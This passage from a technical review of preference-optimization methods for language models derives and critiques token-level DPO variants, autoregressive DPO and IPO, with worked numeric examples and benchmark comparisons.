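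| Response | Reward | Future under the best policy (DPO) | Future under the reference model (TDPO₁) | No future, reward on last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.711 | 0.644 | 0.440 |
| ab | 0 | 0.096 | 0.087 | 0.060 |
| ba | 0 | 0.096 | 0.134 | 0.250 |
| bb | 0 | 0.096 | 0.134 | 0.250 |
| Expected reward minus KL | | 0.954 | 0.937 | 0.717 |

Zeng and colleagues noticed that the gradient of TDPO₁ tends to increase the sequential KL divergence on preferred responses. Their second version, TDPO₂, blocks the gradient through K_w and multiplies the whole extra term by a constant α, which they usually set to 0.5. These are practical adjustments, and with α = 0.5 the quantity inside the sigmoid is no longer the reward difference that the derivation produced.

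"Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" compares the methods by training Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO had an alignment accuracy of 59.4% and an entropy of 3.20. TDPO₁ reached 60.1% accuracy and 4.73 entropy, and TDPO₂ reached 67.3% and 4.92. The term from the derivation, which TDPO₁ adds to DPO, brought most of the extra diversity, as measured by entropy. Nearly all of the extra accuracy came from the later adjustments in TDPO₂.

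Other groups have found less benefit from TDPO. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in four settings with instruction-tuned models, where TDPO scored within one percentage point of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a strong model judges answers to open-ended requests. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that TDPO scored below DPO on Arena-Hard, by 3.5 points for Qwen2-7B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, with confidence intervals of about two points either way.

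### A choice model based on regret

The derivations so far assume that raters respond to the total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, proposes that they respond instead to regret, which measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of optimal decisions. On a dataset of human preferences, the regret model described people's choices better than the total-reward model did, and it led to better-aligned policies.

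*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, derives a direct training loss from this choice model for sequential decisions in general, not only text. The derivation starts from the identity, restated in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), that negative regret equals the discounted sum of optimal advantages. When the objective includes an entropy bonus, the optimal advantage of an action is a constant times its log-probability, and when it includes a KL penalty, the advantage is β times the log-ratio. The policy can therefore replace the advantage in the choice model, leaving no value or partition function to cancel.

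For two complete responses to the same prompt, the summed-reward and regret models predict the same preferences. Without discounting, the optimal advantages sum to the total reward minus V(x), and V(x) cancels in the comparison. The version with a KL penalty then has the same loss as DPO. The two models disagree when raters compare unfinished pieces, or pieces that start in different states. Suppose raters in the two-token example see only the first token. The summed-reward model predicts an even split between "a" and "b", since neither token has received any reward yet. The advantages differ by 1.434, so the regret model predicts that 81% of raters will prefer "a".

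Zeng and colleagues describe their choice model as equivalent to the regret model. The two models give the same preference probabilities for complete responses, but TDPO measures advantages under the reference model, while regret in the original sense compares behaviour with optimal behaviour.

### Giving tokens different weights

DPO multiplies every token's log-ratio by the same β. Some researchers prefer larger weights for the tokens that make a response good or bad, such as the altered salary in the Reddit summary. An exact derivation exists for one kind of weighting. If β may vary with the state, so that each prefix has its own β(s_t), the optimal policy satisfies

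β(s_t) log(π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

and the values telescope as before. Li and colleagues use this argument to justify their method, 2D-DPO, but they let the weight depend on the chosen token as well. Each token then leaves behind the difference between its own weight and the policy's average weight at that position, and these differences do not generally cancel. Their weights are scores that GPT-4 assigns to whole sentences, so they do depend on the chosen words. The final version of 2D-DPO also gives each pair of selected sentences its own sigmoid, which abandons the single comparison.

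TGDPO (Zhu and colleagues) keeps the single comparison and computes its token weights from a model already trained with DPO. If r̂ is β times the log-ratio of a token under that model, the token's weight is 1 + αr̂ in a preferred response and 1 − αr̂ in a dispreferred one. Tokens with a higher estimated reward r̂ therefore count more in preferred responses and less in dispreferred ones.

The derivation optimizes each token for its own reward, without a value for future rewards. This is the procedure that gave "aa" a probability of 0.440. The derivation leaves a weighted sum of log Z(s_t) for each response, and the two sums do not cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop them, arguing that they do not depend on the policy being trained. Because the sigmoid always increases, they argue, adding a constant inside it does not change which policies are better.

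This is correct for one pair with one label. Over a dataset, the constant changes how strongly each pair affects the gradient, and when raters disagree, it also changes the margin that training converges to. Suppose all weights equal one, which reduces TGDPO to DPO, and 88% of raters prefer "aa" to "ba". With the partition terms, the average loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 0.566. Without them, it is lowest when they differ by 2. In this case, dropping the terms happens to cancel the error of ignoring the future. No such result covers TGDPO's actual weights, which depend both on the chosen token and on whether the response won, so the method has to be justified by its results.

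Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from each model and used a reward model, PairRM or ArmoRM, to choose the best and worst. The table gives win rates in percent against versions of GPT-4, with DPO first and TGDPO second.

| Model and source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 43.9 | 30.4 / 34.3 | 37.5 / 41.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 42.5 | 36.2 / 40.5 | 46.3 / 45.0 |
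| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 35.8 | 23.2 / 25.4 | 29.4 / 36.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 43.0 | 26.4 / 30.7 | 43.1 / 46.9 |

TGDPO did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The difference was larger when training continued until the loss converged. On Arena-Hard, with Llama-3-8B and PairRM labels, DPO then fell to 17.9%, below the 21.4% the model scored before preference training, while TGDPO stayed at 34.3%.

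Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, derive token weights using importance sampling, which estimates averages over one distribution from samples of another. They imagine an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every position, and reweight the real data to resemble it. They estimate each token's reward, limit it to a fixed range, and use its exponential as the weight. For dispreferred responses they reverse the sign of the reward in the exponent, so that low-reward tokens count most. They estimate the reward by comparing the probabilities that two contrasting models give to the token. In the most successful version, they train one model with ordinary DPO and the other with DPO on swapped labels.

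As in TDPO, the partition terms cancel within each step when the derivation subtracts an average. They cancel only because Liu and colleagues hold the weight fixed for all the tokens that could have appeared at a position, although the estimated weight depends on the token that did appear. They also average over the policy's distribution instead of the reference model's. This leaves a weighted KL(π‖π_ref), which they subtract from the token's log-ratio. (Their appendix reverses the two distributions partway through, but the main text has the direction that follows from the calculation.) Setting every weight in TIS-DPO to one does not give TDPO₁, because the KL term has the opposite sign and direction, even though Liu and colleagues describe TIS-DPO as TDPO with token weights.

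The leftover KL term has little practical effect. When LLaMA2-7B was trained with TIS-DPO on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the term lowered the share of responses a classifier rated as safe from 96.7% to 95.3%. The weights mattered much more. Setting them all to one lowered the share to 74.9%, about the same as DPO's 74.4%, and random weights lowered it to 21%. GPT-4 preferred TIS-DPO's responses to DPO's in 79.3% of comparisons.

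The quality of the weights matters just as much. When Liu and colleagues formed the contrasting pair by giving the same model a "harmless" and a "harmful" prompt, only 75.9% of responses were safe, and the win rate against DPO was 49.4%. The better weights require training two additional models. Gains outside safety were also smaller. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, rose from 4.1 to 4.3.

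## Autoregressive DPO: one comparison for each prefix

TDPO and similar methods split a response into tokens but still apply the Bradley–Terry model once per pair of responses. Autoregressive DPO (Oi et al., ICML 2026) applies it once per pair of prefixes, which moves the sum over tokens from inside the log-sigmoid to outside it.

The token-level derivation with soft values gives exactly the DPO loss. Oi and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when, in a plain-language summary of the paper, they call DPO internally inconsistent because it compares whole responses while a language model writes one token at a time. The case for autoregressive DPO has to be that prefix comparisons might describe preferences better or train better models.

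Asking people to rate unfinished responses is unrealistic, as Oi and colleagues note, so training a separate reward model on prefixes would be hard. One practical advantage of DPO is that it has no separate reward model, so its implicit reward can be made finer without new labels. The drawback is that one label on a pair of complete responses has to serve as the label for every pair of prefixes.

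### From prefix rewards to the loss

A prefix is a state s_t plus the next token y_t, so its reward is the token reward r(s_t, y_t). The derivation takes four steps.

1. Split the reward of a complete response into prefix rewards, r(x, y) = Σ_t r(s_t, y_t).

2. Give each next token its own optimal-policy formula,

   π*(y_t|s_t) = π_ref(y_t|s_t) exp(r(s_t, y_t)/β)/Z(s_t),

where Z(s_t) makes the next-token probabilities add up to one.

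3. Apply the Bradley–Terry model at every position and multiply the results:

   p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = Π_t σ(r(s_w,t, y_w,t) − r(s_l,t, y_l,t)).

4. Replace each prefix reward with β times the token's log-ratio under the policy in training, and take the negative logarithm.

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so each position gets its own sigmoid. Writing d_t = β(h_w,t − h_l,t) for the margin at position t, the two losses are

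DPO: −log σ(Σ_t d_t)

Autoregressive DPO: −Σ_t log σ(d_t)

Step 3 moves the sum outside the sigmoid. In an appendix to the TIS-DPO paper, Liu and colleagues also start from a reward that is a sum over tokens, but they apply the Bradley–Terry model to the totals, so the sum stays inside the sigmoid.

Each comparison is nominally between two prefixes, but it compares only what their last tokens add. A rater who judged the unfinished answers as wholes would respond to the running totals d_1, d_1 + d_2 and so on, and assuming such a rater would give yet another loss.

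### Margins of +2 and −1

Suppose two responses have two tokens each, with a margin of +2 at the first position and −1 at the second. DPO adds the margins to get 1, and its loss is −log σ(1), or 0.313. Both positions have the same gradient weight, σ(−1) = 0.269. In autoregressive DPO, the first position contributes 0.127 to the loss and the second 1.313, for a total of 1.440. The gradient weights are σ(−2) = 0.119 and σ(1) = 0.731, so the second position has about six times the weight of the first.

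Before training starts, every margin is zero and every weight is one half under both losses, so the first gradient step is identical. The losses diverge only as margins grow.

The extra weight on the second position may help if the margin there is negative because the policy has not yet learned that token. But if the preferred response contains a misspelling at that point, the margin should be negative, and autoregressive DPO gives the most weight to the misspelling. DPO allows a negative margin at one position as long as the total favours the preferred response. Matching tokens by position is also crude. Once two solutions to a mathematics problem diverge, their fortieth tokens may belong to different steps of the argument, and a label on the complete solutions does not show how those two tokens compare.

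### Token length and feedback length

Oi and colleagues distinguish a response's token length, the number of tokens, from its feedback length, the number of units that get their own comparison. In DPO the feedback length is always one, and in the token-by-token loss above it equals the token length. Cutting a response into segments gives values in between. The loss then sums the log-ratios within each segment inside one sigmoid and adds the log-sigmoids of the segments.

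The paper divides responses into segments in two ways. The static method cuts after every k tokens and pads the end of the shorter response. The adaptive method divides each response into m nearly equal segments, so in a response of T tokens, segment i ends at token iT/m, rounded down. With m = 1, the adaptive loss is the DPO loss.

If a preferred response has ten tokens and a dispreferred one has seven, static cuts with k = 4 divide the first into segments of 4, 4 and 2 tokens and the second into segments of 4 and 3. The rest of the second is padding, so the last comparison sets two real tokens against padding alone. Adaptive cuts with m = 4 give segments of 2, 3, 2 and 3 tokens in the first response and 1, 2, 2 and 2 in the second, with no padding. *自己回帰性を組み込んだ直接選好最適化* (大井, 鵜飼 and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese conference paper on the same method, attributes the generally better results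 of adaptive cuts to this difference.

Adaptive cuts avoid the problem only when there are enough tokens. The formal definition requires at least one token per segment, but the rounding formula doesn't guarantee it. Cutting seven tokens into sixteen segments leaves nine segments empty. If the other response has a different length, some of its tokens are compared with an empty segment, which has a log-ratio of zero, much like padding.

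### The product is not a probability

When a rater must choose one of two responses, the probabilities of the two choices must add up to one. The product in step 3 does not meet this requirement, as an example not in the paper shows. With margins of +2 and −1 at two positions, the probability of preferring the first response is 0.881 × 0.269 = 0.237, and the probability of preferring the second is 0.119 × 0.731 = 0.087. These add up to 0.324. The remaining 0.676 is the probability that the first response is preferred at one position and the second at the other, and the model does not specify which response the rater chooses in that case.

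The obvious repair is to divide by the sum. Because σ(d)/σ(−d) = exp(d), the ratio of the two products is exp(Σ_t d_t), and dividing gives

Π_t σ(d_t) / (Π_t σ(d_t) + Π_t σ(−d_t)) = σ(Σ_t d_t).

This is the probability in DPO. In the example, 0.237/0.324 is 0.731, which is σ(1). Properly normalizing the prefix-wise choice model therefore gives the original loss.

The same algebra splits the autoregressive loss into the DPO loss and a second term, the negative logarithm of the probability that all positions agree. In the example, the DPO loss is 0.313 and the second term is 1.127, which add up to 1.440. The second term is never negative, so autoregressive DPO minimizes an upper bound on the DPO loss. This term stays the same when every margin changes sign, so it doesn't depend on which response won. Minimizing it favours margins that all have the same sign. That could be useful regularization,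 but it does not follow from anything the raters reported.

### Partition functions of different prefixes

In the original derivation, as Rafailov and colleagues show, Z(x) cancels because both responses share a prompt. Solving step 2 for the prefix reward gives

r(s_t, y_t) = β log(π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) + β log Z(s_t),

and here the last term cancels only while the two responses are still identical. After the first token that differs, a gap of β log Z(s_w,t) − β log Z(s_l,t) remains at each position.

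Oi and colleagues remove this gap in an appendix by choosing a normalized reward. They subtract β log Z(s_t) from every prefix reward so that the new reward's partition function equals one. This doesn't change any next-token probability, so they treat the two rewards as equivalent.

The rewards are equivalent for the policy but not for the choice model, as the two-token example shows. The response "aa" has a reward of 2, the other responses have 0, and β = 1. With the reward on the last token, we subtract 1.434 from the second-token reward after "a" and 0 after "b". This lowers the reward of "aa" from 2 to 0.566, so it now exceeds that of "ba" by only 0.566. The reward of "ab", which was equal to that of "ba", is now 1.434 lower. In DPO, the shift depends only on the prompt, so no comparison changes.

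Choosing the normalized reward therefore assumes that raters respond to how good a token is compared with the alternatives after the same prefix, not to how good it is outright. This assumption resembles the regret model, and the normalized reward is exactly the optimal advantage if the prefix rewards already include the value of later tokens.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also applies a Bradley–Terry model to each pair of next tokens and multiplies across positions, so the missing probability affects its model too. But it keeps a correction weight for the partition terms at each position, because terms that depend only on the prefix no longer cancel when the prefixes differ. One version, TBPO-Q, trains a small extra network to estimate log Z(s_t). The other, TBPO-A, compares advantages under the reference model, which replaces the partition functions with a difference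 of KL divergences like the one in TDPO.

### Which optimum survives

Oi and colleagues also argue that their formulation preserves the optimal policy of the KL-regularized objective. Their proof adds the prefix rewards to recover the reward of the complete response, then normalizes once over all complete responses. The resulting policy is optimal, but the loss is derived from the policy in step 2, which normalizes at every token. The two policies agree only if the product of Z(s_t) along a response is the same for every response.

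Whether that condition holds depends on how the reward is split among the tokens. In the two-token example, it fails when the last token gets the whole reward, which gave "aa" a probability of 0.440 instead of 0.711. It holds when the reward is split using soft values, which give 1.434 to a first "a", 0.566 to a second "a" after it, −1.434 to a "b" after "a", and zero to everything else. The token rewards still add up to the correct total for each response, and every partition function after the first token equals one.

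Every reward can be split this way, so some prefix reward always yields the optimal policy. This is a weaker version of the paper's claim. The paper's proof covers any additive split, which is too broad.

In practice, raters judge complete responses. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry model on total reward and compare pairs drawn from the reference model. A response beginning with "a" then beats one beginning with "b" 88.1% of the time if it is "aa" and 50% of the time if it is "ab". The average is 69.0%, so the first-position loss is lowest when "a" has a probability of 0.690. By a similar calculation, the second-position loss is lowest when "a" follows "a" with probability 0.756. A model that minimizes both losses therefore gives "aa" a probability of 0.522, compared with 0.711 for DPO on the same labels.

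The shortfall persists even with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class, because the label for a first token reflects the average quality of its continuations in the data, including the bad ones. The first "a" therefore gets too little credit. Real training runs are short and usually have one label per pair, so they stop well before either limit. The calculation is more relevant to interpreting the loss than to predicting benchmark scores.

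### Mathematics results

Oi and colleagues trained four open models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and tested them on held-out GSM8K problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each model answered every training problem 64 times, and the researchers randomly drew one correct and one incorrect answer as the preference pair, so no human compared answers. They dropped problems that a model always got right or always got wrong.

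The DPO and autoregressive DPO runs used the same data, learning rate and number of passes, and both set β = 1. Both used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The autoregressive runs used adaptive cuts with 256 segments. The table gives accuracy in percent, with DPO first and autoregressive DPO second.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.37 / 68.08 | 18.00 / 21.00 |
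| Gemma-3-12B | 77.03 / 78.32 | 39.80 / 41.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 86.96 / 88.10 | 53.80 / 55.40 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 67.78 / 69.98 | 32.00 / 33.40 |

Across three training runs, the standard deviations were at most 0.29 points on GSM8K and 0.73 on MATH500. They measure variation between runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. The MATH500 gains are 7 to 15 problems out of 500, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or 11 problems. Still, all eight differences favour autoregressive DPO, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

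The researchers made the same change to cDPO, a variant that weights each token in an incorrect answer by how much it seems to contribute to the error. Accuracy rose again in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.7 points on GSM8K and by 0.4 to 3.4 on MATH500. Qwen-3-8B with this combination had the highest GSM8K score in the study, 91.74%.

The researchers also varied the cuts. The first table gives the resulting accuracy on GSM8K.

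| Cut | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 8 tokens | 65.0 | 76.9 | 87.8 | 68.4 |
| Static, 4 tokens | 66.3 | 77.4 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| Static, 2 tokens | 66.6 | 77.6 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Static, 1 token | 66.4 | 78.1 | 88.5 | 70.4 |
| Adaptive, 1 segment (DPO) | 64.4 | 77.0 | 87.0 | 67.8 |
| Adaptive, 2 segments | 64.3 | 76.9 | 88.0 | 68.6 |
| Adaptive, 16 segments | 64.5 | 77.1 | 87.3 | 68.8 |
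| Adaptive, 128 segments | 66.7 | 77.6 | 89.2 | 69.8 |
| Adaptive, 256 segments | 68.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 70.0 |
| Adaptive, 512 segments | 67.3 | 77.9 | 88.0 | 70.4 |

The second gives the accuracy of the same models on MATH500.

| Cut | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 8 tokens | 18.2 | 40.0 | 54.2 | 32.0 |
| Static, 4 tokens | 17.4 | 40.8 | 54.2 | 32.0 |
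| Static, 2 tokens | 18.6 | 41.2 | 54.2 | 33.6 |
| Static, 1 token | 18.0 | 39.8 | 54.4 | 34.8 |
| Adaptive, 1 segment (DPO) | 18.0 | 39.8 | 53.8 | 32.0 |
| Adaptive, 2 segments | 19.6 | 40.2 | 53.8 | 33.4 |
| Adaptive, 16 segments | 18.0 | 40.8 | 52.4 | 33.4 |
| Adaptive, 128 segments | 18.2 | 41.0 | 54.6 | 33.6 |
| Adaptive, 256 segments | 21.0 | 41.2 | 55.4 | 33.4 |
| Adaptive, 512 segments | 19.0 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 34.4 |

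Oi and colleagues report no confirmed improvement with sixteen segments or fewer. Two segments slightly lowered GSM8K accuracy for Llama and Gemma, and sixteen lowered Qwen's MATH500 score from 53.8 to 52.4. They suggest that so few cuts may divide an answer at unnatural places. With 128 segments or more, every score in both tables is higher than DPO's.

The paper also describes static cuts of four tokens or fewer as consistently better than DPO, which holds on GSM8K but not on MATH500. There, Llama drops to 17.4 with four-token segments, and single-token segments only tie with DPO for Llama and Gemma.

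The main results use 256 segments, which is also the best row for Llama and Gemma on both tests. With 128 segments, Llama's gain on MATH500 shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.2, and its gain on GSM8K from 3.7 to 2.4. Nothing in the theory favours 256 over 128, so part of the headline gain may come from having picked the best setting after the fact. At 512 segments many must be empty, since the trained models' GSM8K answers average between 258 and 519 in length. (The paper doesn't give the unit, but a response can't have more tokens than characters.)

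Further tests on GSM8K with Llama gave the same ranking. Autoregressive DPO scored higher at three sizes of LoRA matrices, by 2.3 points at the smallest and 4.4 at the largest. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, DPO scored 88.10 and autoregressive DPO scored 89.23. Autoregressive DPO also scored higher when all the weights were trained, by 67.32 to 64.37. But the DPO scores in that test match the LoRA scores to the second decimal on both benchmarks, so the table may repeat the earlier baseline.

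### Longer answers, little extra computation

Oi and colleagues describe the answers after autoregressive DPO as slightly longer than after DPO, which is fair for most models but not for Gemma. The average length of Llama's GSM8K answers rose from 318 to 343, and Qwen's answers got a little shorter. Gemma's MATH500 answers grew from 895 to 2,192, while its accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

They suggest that step-by-step comparisons encourage a model to spell out its reasoning. The average lengths can't confirm this, because a few answers that run on until a length limit would also raise them. With cDPO, average lengths mostly fell, and Llama's on MATH500 dropped from 1,860 to 847.

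Autoregressive DPO takes only slightly more computation than DPO because both losses use the same token probabilities. Training Llama on GSM8K took 2,202 seconds with DPO and 2,327 seconds with the slowest autoregressive setting, 5.7% longer. The 256-segment version took 2,226 seconds.

### Conversation results

For conversation, Oi and colleagues followed the set-up of the SimPO experiments. They sampled several answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used the reward model PairRM to choose the preferred and dispreferred ones. The table gives scores with standard errors. The first column shows the win rate adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

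| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 ± 0.75 | 25.3 ± 1.28 | 22.3 ± 1.5 | 6.9 ± 0.08 |
| DPO | 40.3 ± 0.81 | 37.9 ± 1.46 | 32.6 ± 1.4 | 7.0 ± 0.08 |
| SimPO | 44.7 ± 0.80 | 40.5 ± 1.47 | 33.8 ± 1.4 | 7.0 ± 0.08 |
| Autoregressive DPO | 45.8 ± 0.79 | 41.1 ± 1.49 | 34.4 ± 1.4 | 7.1 ± 0.09 |

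The length-controlled lead over DPO is 5.5 points, nearly five times its standard error if the errors are independent. The lead over SimPO is 1.1 points, about one standard error. On Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, the differences from DPO are also about one standard error or less.

The autoregressive row comes from a run with 128 segments. With 256 segments, the setting used for mathematics, the length-controlled score was 44.6, level with SimPO. The score was 41.0 with two segments and 44.1 with sixteen, so using more segments helped here too, but most of the gain came by sixteen.

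Every DPO and SimPO score in the table matches the one Meng and colleagues published in 2024, to the last printed digit. Independent retraining would be unlikely to reproduce eight scores exactly, so the baselines probably come from the earlier work. If so, the comparison mixes training runs by different groups, which the standard errors do not account for. The DPO run by Zhu and colleagues, with the same base model and PairRM labels, scored 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The evaluations may differ in detail, but two DPO runs can evidently differ by a few points.

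### Order of assumptions or slower saturation

In the mathematics experiments, the data, learning rate and β stayed the same while the number of segments went from 1 to 256, so the change of loss probably caused the gains. But moving the sum also changes how quickly the gradient fades, so the gains do not establish that applying the choice model after factorization describes preferences better.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) explains why that matters. In DPO, β both scales the whole gradient and determines how soon the gradient fades as Δ, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, grows. In tests with Qwen3-4B-Instruct at a fixed learning rate, a very small β barely moved the policy. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

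Kruzhilov did not test autoregressive DPO, but the same reasoning applies to it. Suppose the total margin βΔ is spread evenly over m segments. The autoregressive loss is then

−m log σ(βΔ/m),

which is m times the DPO loss with β divided by m. A total margin of 10 reduces the gradient weight in DPO to 0.00005. Over 256 segments, each margin is 0.039 and each weight is still 0.49. Dividing β = 1 by 256 gives about 0.004. The factor m in front matters less, because AdamW, the optimizer in the mathematics experiments, rescales its updates by the recent size of the gradients.

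The experiments lack a control that uses DPO with a much smaller β and a retuned learning rate. Oi and colleagues tried β = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on GSM8K. For Gemma and Qwen, DPO did best at 0.5, the smallest value, so its optimum may be lower. With the best tested β for each method, autoregressive DPO beat DPO by 4.2 points for Llama, 2.3 for DeepSeek, 1.1 for Gemma and 0.8 for Qwen.

Slower saturation would also explain the training curves, in which finer cuts produced a wider gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred answers. An analysis of Llama's prefix rewards suggests credit assignment more strongly. Early in training, the margins were concentrated in the middle and later parts of the answers, then they shifted towards the beginning, and finally to the last few steps. Oi and colleagues interpret this as the model first correcting late reasoning, then the set-up, then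 the final answer. Without the same analysis for DPO, one can't tell how much of the pattern is due to the prefix-wise loss.

Saturation alone doesn't easily explain some results. If margins were even across segments, two segments at β = 1 should perform like DPO at β = 0.5. For Qwen, the GSM8K scores nearly match, at 87.95 and 87.87. For Llama, two segments scored 64.29 and DPO 62.47, and DeepSeek shows a similar gap. For Gemma, DPO scored 0.8 points higher. Real margins are uneven, so the distribution of weight among segments probably matters too.

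Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing the derivation itself. They trained Llama 3 8B with and without the correction for different prefixes and averaged its scores on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. DPO scored 66.24, token-level comparisons without the correction scored 68.37, and the two corrected versions scored 70.38 and 70.50. About half of the improvement over DPO therefore came from restoring the terms that autoregressive DPO removes.

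Nguyen's group, however, used a loss that is not logistic. With their settings, its gradient does not fade to zero however large the margin becomes, so the 2.1 points gained without the correction have the same two possible explanations as before. The gradient of BPO, a response-level loss from the same family, does not fade either, yet BPO scored only 65.72 in their tests. This is evidence against saturation as the whole explanation, although the group had to reimplement BPO and used the hyperparameters from its original paper.

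## IPO and other changes to the choice model

Almost every loss so far converts reward differences into choice probabilities with a sigmoid. IPO starts from the preference probabilities themselves, which leads to a squared loss instead of a logistic one. Other researchers keep a reward for each response and change the curve that turns rewards into choices, or add a third outcome for ties.

### Deriving IPO

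Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ as a response to a given prompt. These probabilities can follow any pattern, including cycles. Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The win rate of y against μ is

p(y ≻ μ) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) p(y ≻ y′),

where a response wins half of its comparisons with itself. The derivation by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues then takes six steps.

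1. Maximize the policy's average win rate minus τ KL(π‖π_ref). As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, this is the usual KL-regularized objective with the win rate as the reward. The constant τ has the role of β.

2. Solve for the optimal policy, which is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ)/Z.

3. Write h(y, y′) for the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y′. The partition function cancels, as in DPO, and the optimal policy satisfies

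   h(y, y′) = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/τ.

4. Turn this equation into a loss by squaring the difference between its two sides and averaging over pairs drawn from μ. If μ and π_ref cover the same responses and the policy class is unrestricted, π* is the only minimizer.

5. Replace the unknown win rates with labels. Let I be 1 if the rater chose y and 0 if the rater chose y′. The loss E[(h(y, y′) − I/τ)²] differs from the one in step 4 only by a constant.

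6. Use each label in both directions. A recorded pair counts once as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. The average of (h − 1/τ)² and h² equals (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

   E[(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²].

Step 5 is surprising because the average label for a single pair is not the difference in win rates. The two losses agree only after averaging over all pairs. Since h is a term for y minus the same term for y′, averaging multiplies each response's log-ratio by its average label over all its opponents, which is its win rate. The two expanded losses then match because the average win rate under μ is one half.

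Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues present IPO as one case of ΨPO, a wider family in which a function Ψ transforms each preference probability before the averaging. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average equals the reward minus a constant, and the optimal policy is the same as DPO's. IPO leaves the probabilities unchanged, which makes step 5 possible. A single label can give an unbiased estimate of p but not of its log-odds, because the average of any numbers assigned to yes and no is linear in p.

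### Where the sampling of pairs enters

The win rate depends on the distribution μ, so the same rater preferences can produce different policies when μ changes. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A. If the three responses are equally common under μ, each has a win rate of 0.5, and IPO leaves the reference model unchanged. If half the responses are B and a quarter each are A and C, the win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. With τ = 0.1, IPO then multiplies the reference model's odds of A against C by e², or about 7.4, although most raters prefer C to A.

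Step 5 also requires both responses in a pair to be sampled independently from μ. A dataset that pairs the best response with the worst violates this condition. The squared loss still has a minimizer, but it may not match the win rates.

### Preference probabilities of 0.9 and 1

Suppose there are only two responses and raters prefer the first with probability 0.9. If both are equally common, the first has a win rate of (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 and the second 0.3, so IPO sets the gap h between their log-ratios to 0.4/τ. DPO sets σ(βh) = 0.9, so h = log(9)/β, or about 2.197/β.

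| Preference probability | DPO gap | IPO gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.197/β | 0.4/τ |
| 0.99 | 4.595/β | 0.49/τ |
| 1 | infinite | 0.5/τ |

When every rater prefers the first of two responses, no finite reward difference fits their preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. DPO then gives the second response zero probability, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is. IPO with a uniform reference model and τ = 1 gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5), or about 62%, and a larger τ brings it closer to 50%.

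For two responses, the IPO gap h is (p − 1/2)/τ, whatever their frequencies in the data. Solving for p gives p = 1/2 + τh, so p is a linear function of the gap, whereas in DPO it is a sigmoid. With more responses, minimizing the IPO loss fits this line by least squares. IPO does not need the line to describe raters accurately, but a linear choice model would suggest the same loss.

### One label per pair

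Preference datasets commonly have only one label per pair, so the observed preference probability is 0 or 1 even though raters may rarely be unanimous. Suppose the true probability is 0.8. The correct DPO gap is 1.386/β, but a single label pushes the gap towards plus infinity four times in five and towards minus infinity otherwise. The correct IPO gap is 0.3/τ, and a single label sets the target to +0.5/τ or −0.5/τ. The IPO target is therefore also too large or has the wrong sign, but the error is bounded. If the network gives many similar pairs the same gap, their IPO targets average out to exactly 0.3/τ.

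*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) proves the result for whole datasets. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response, so training can change the margin of one pair without affecting any other. The DPO loss is a sum of terms −log σ(margin), and each term approaches its lower bound of zero only as its margin goes to infinity. Minimizing the loss therefore drives the odds of every preferred response against its rival to infinity, for any β. Fisch and colleagues explain that β can only slow the approach to this solution.

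The ratio is infinite whenever the dispreferred response has zero probability and the preferred one has any positive probability. Suppose the dataset contains the pairs (A, B) and (C, D). A policy can then minimize the DPO loss by giving A and C 0.1% each, B and D zero, and the other 99.8% to a response that no rater saw.

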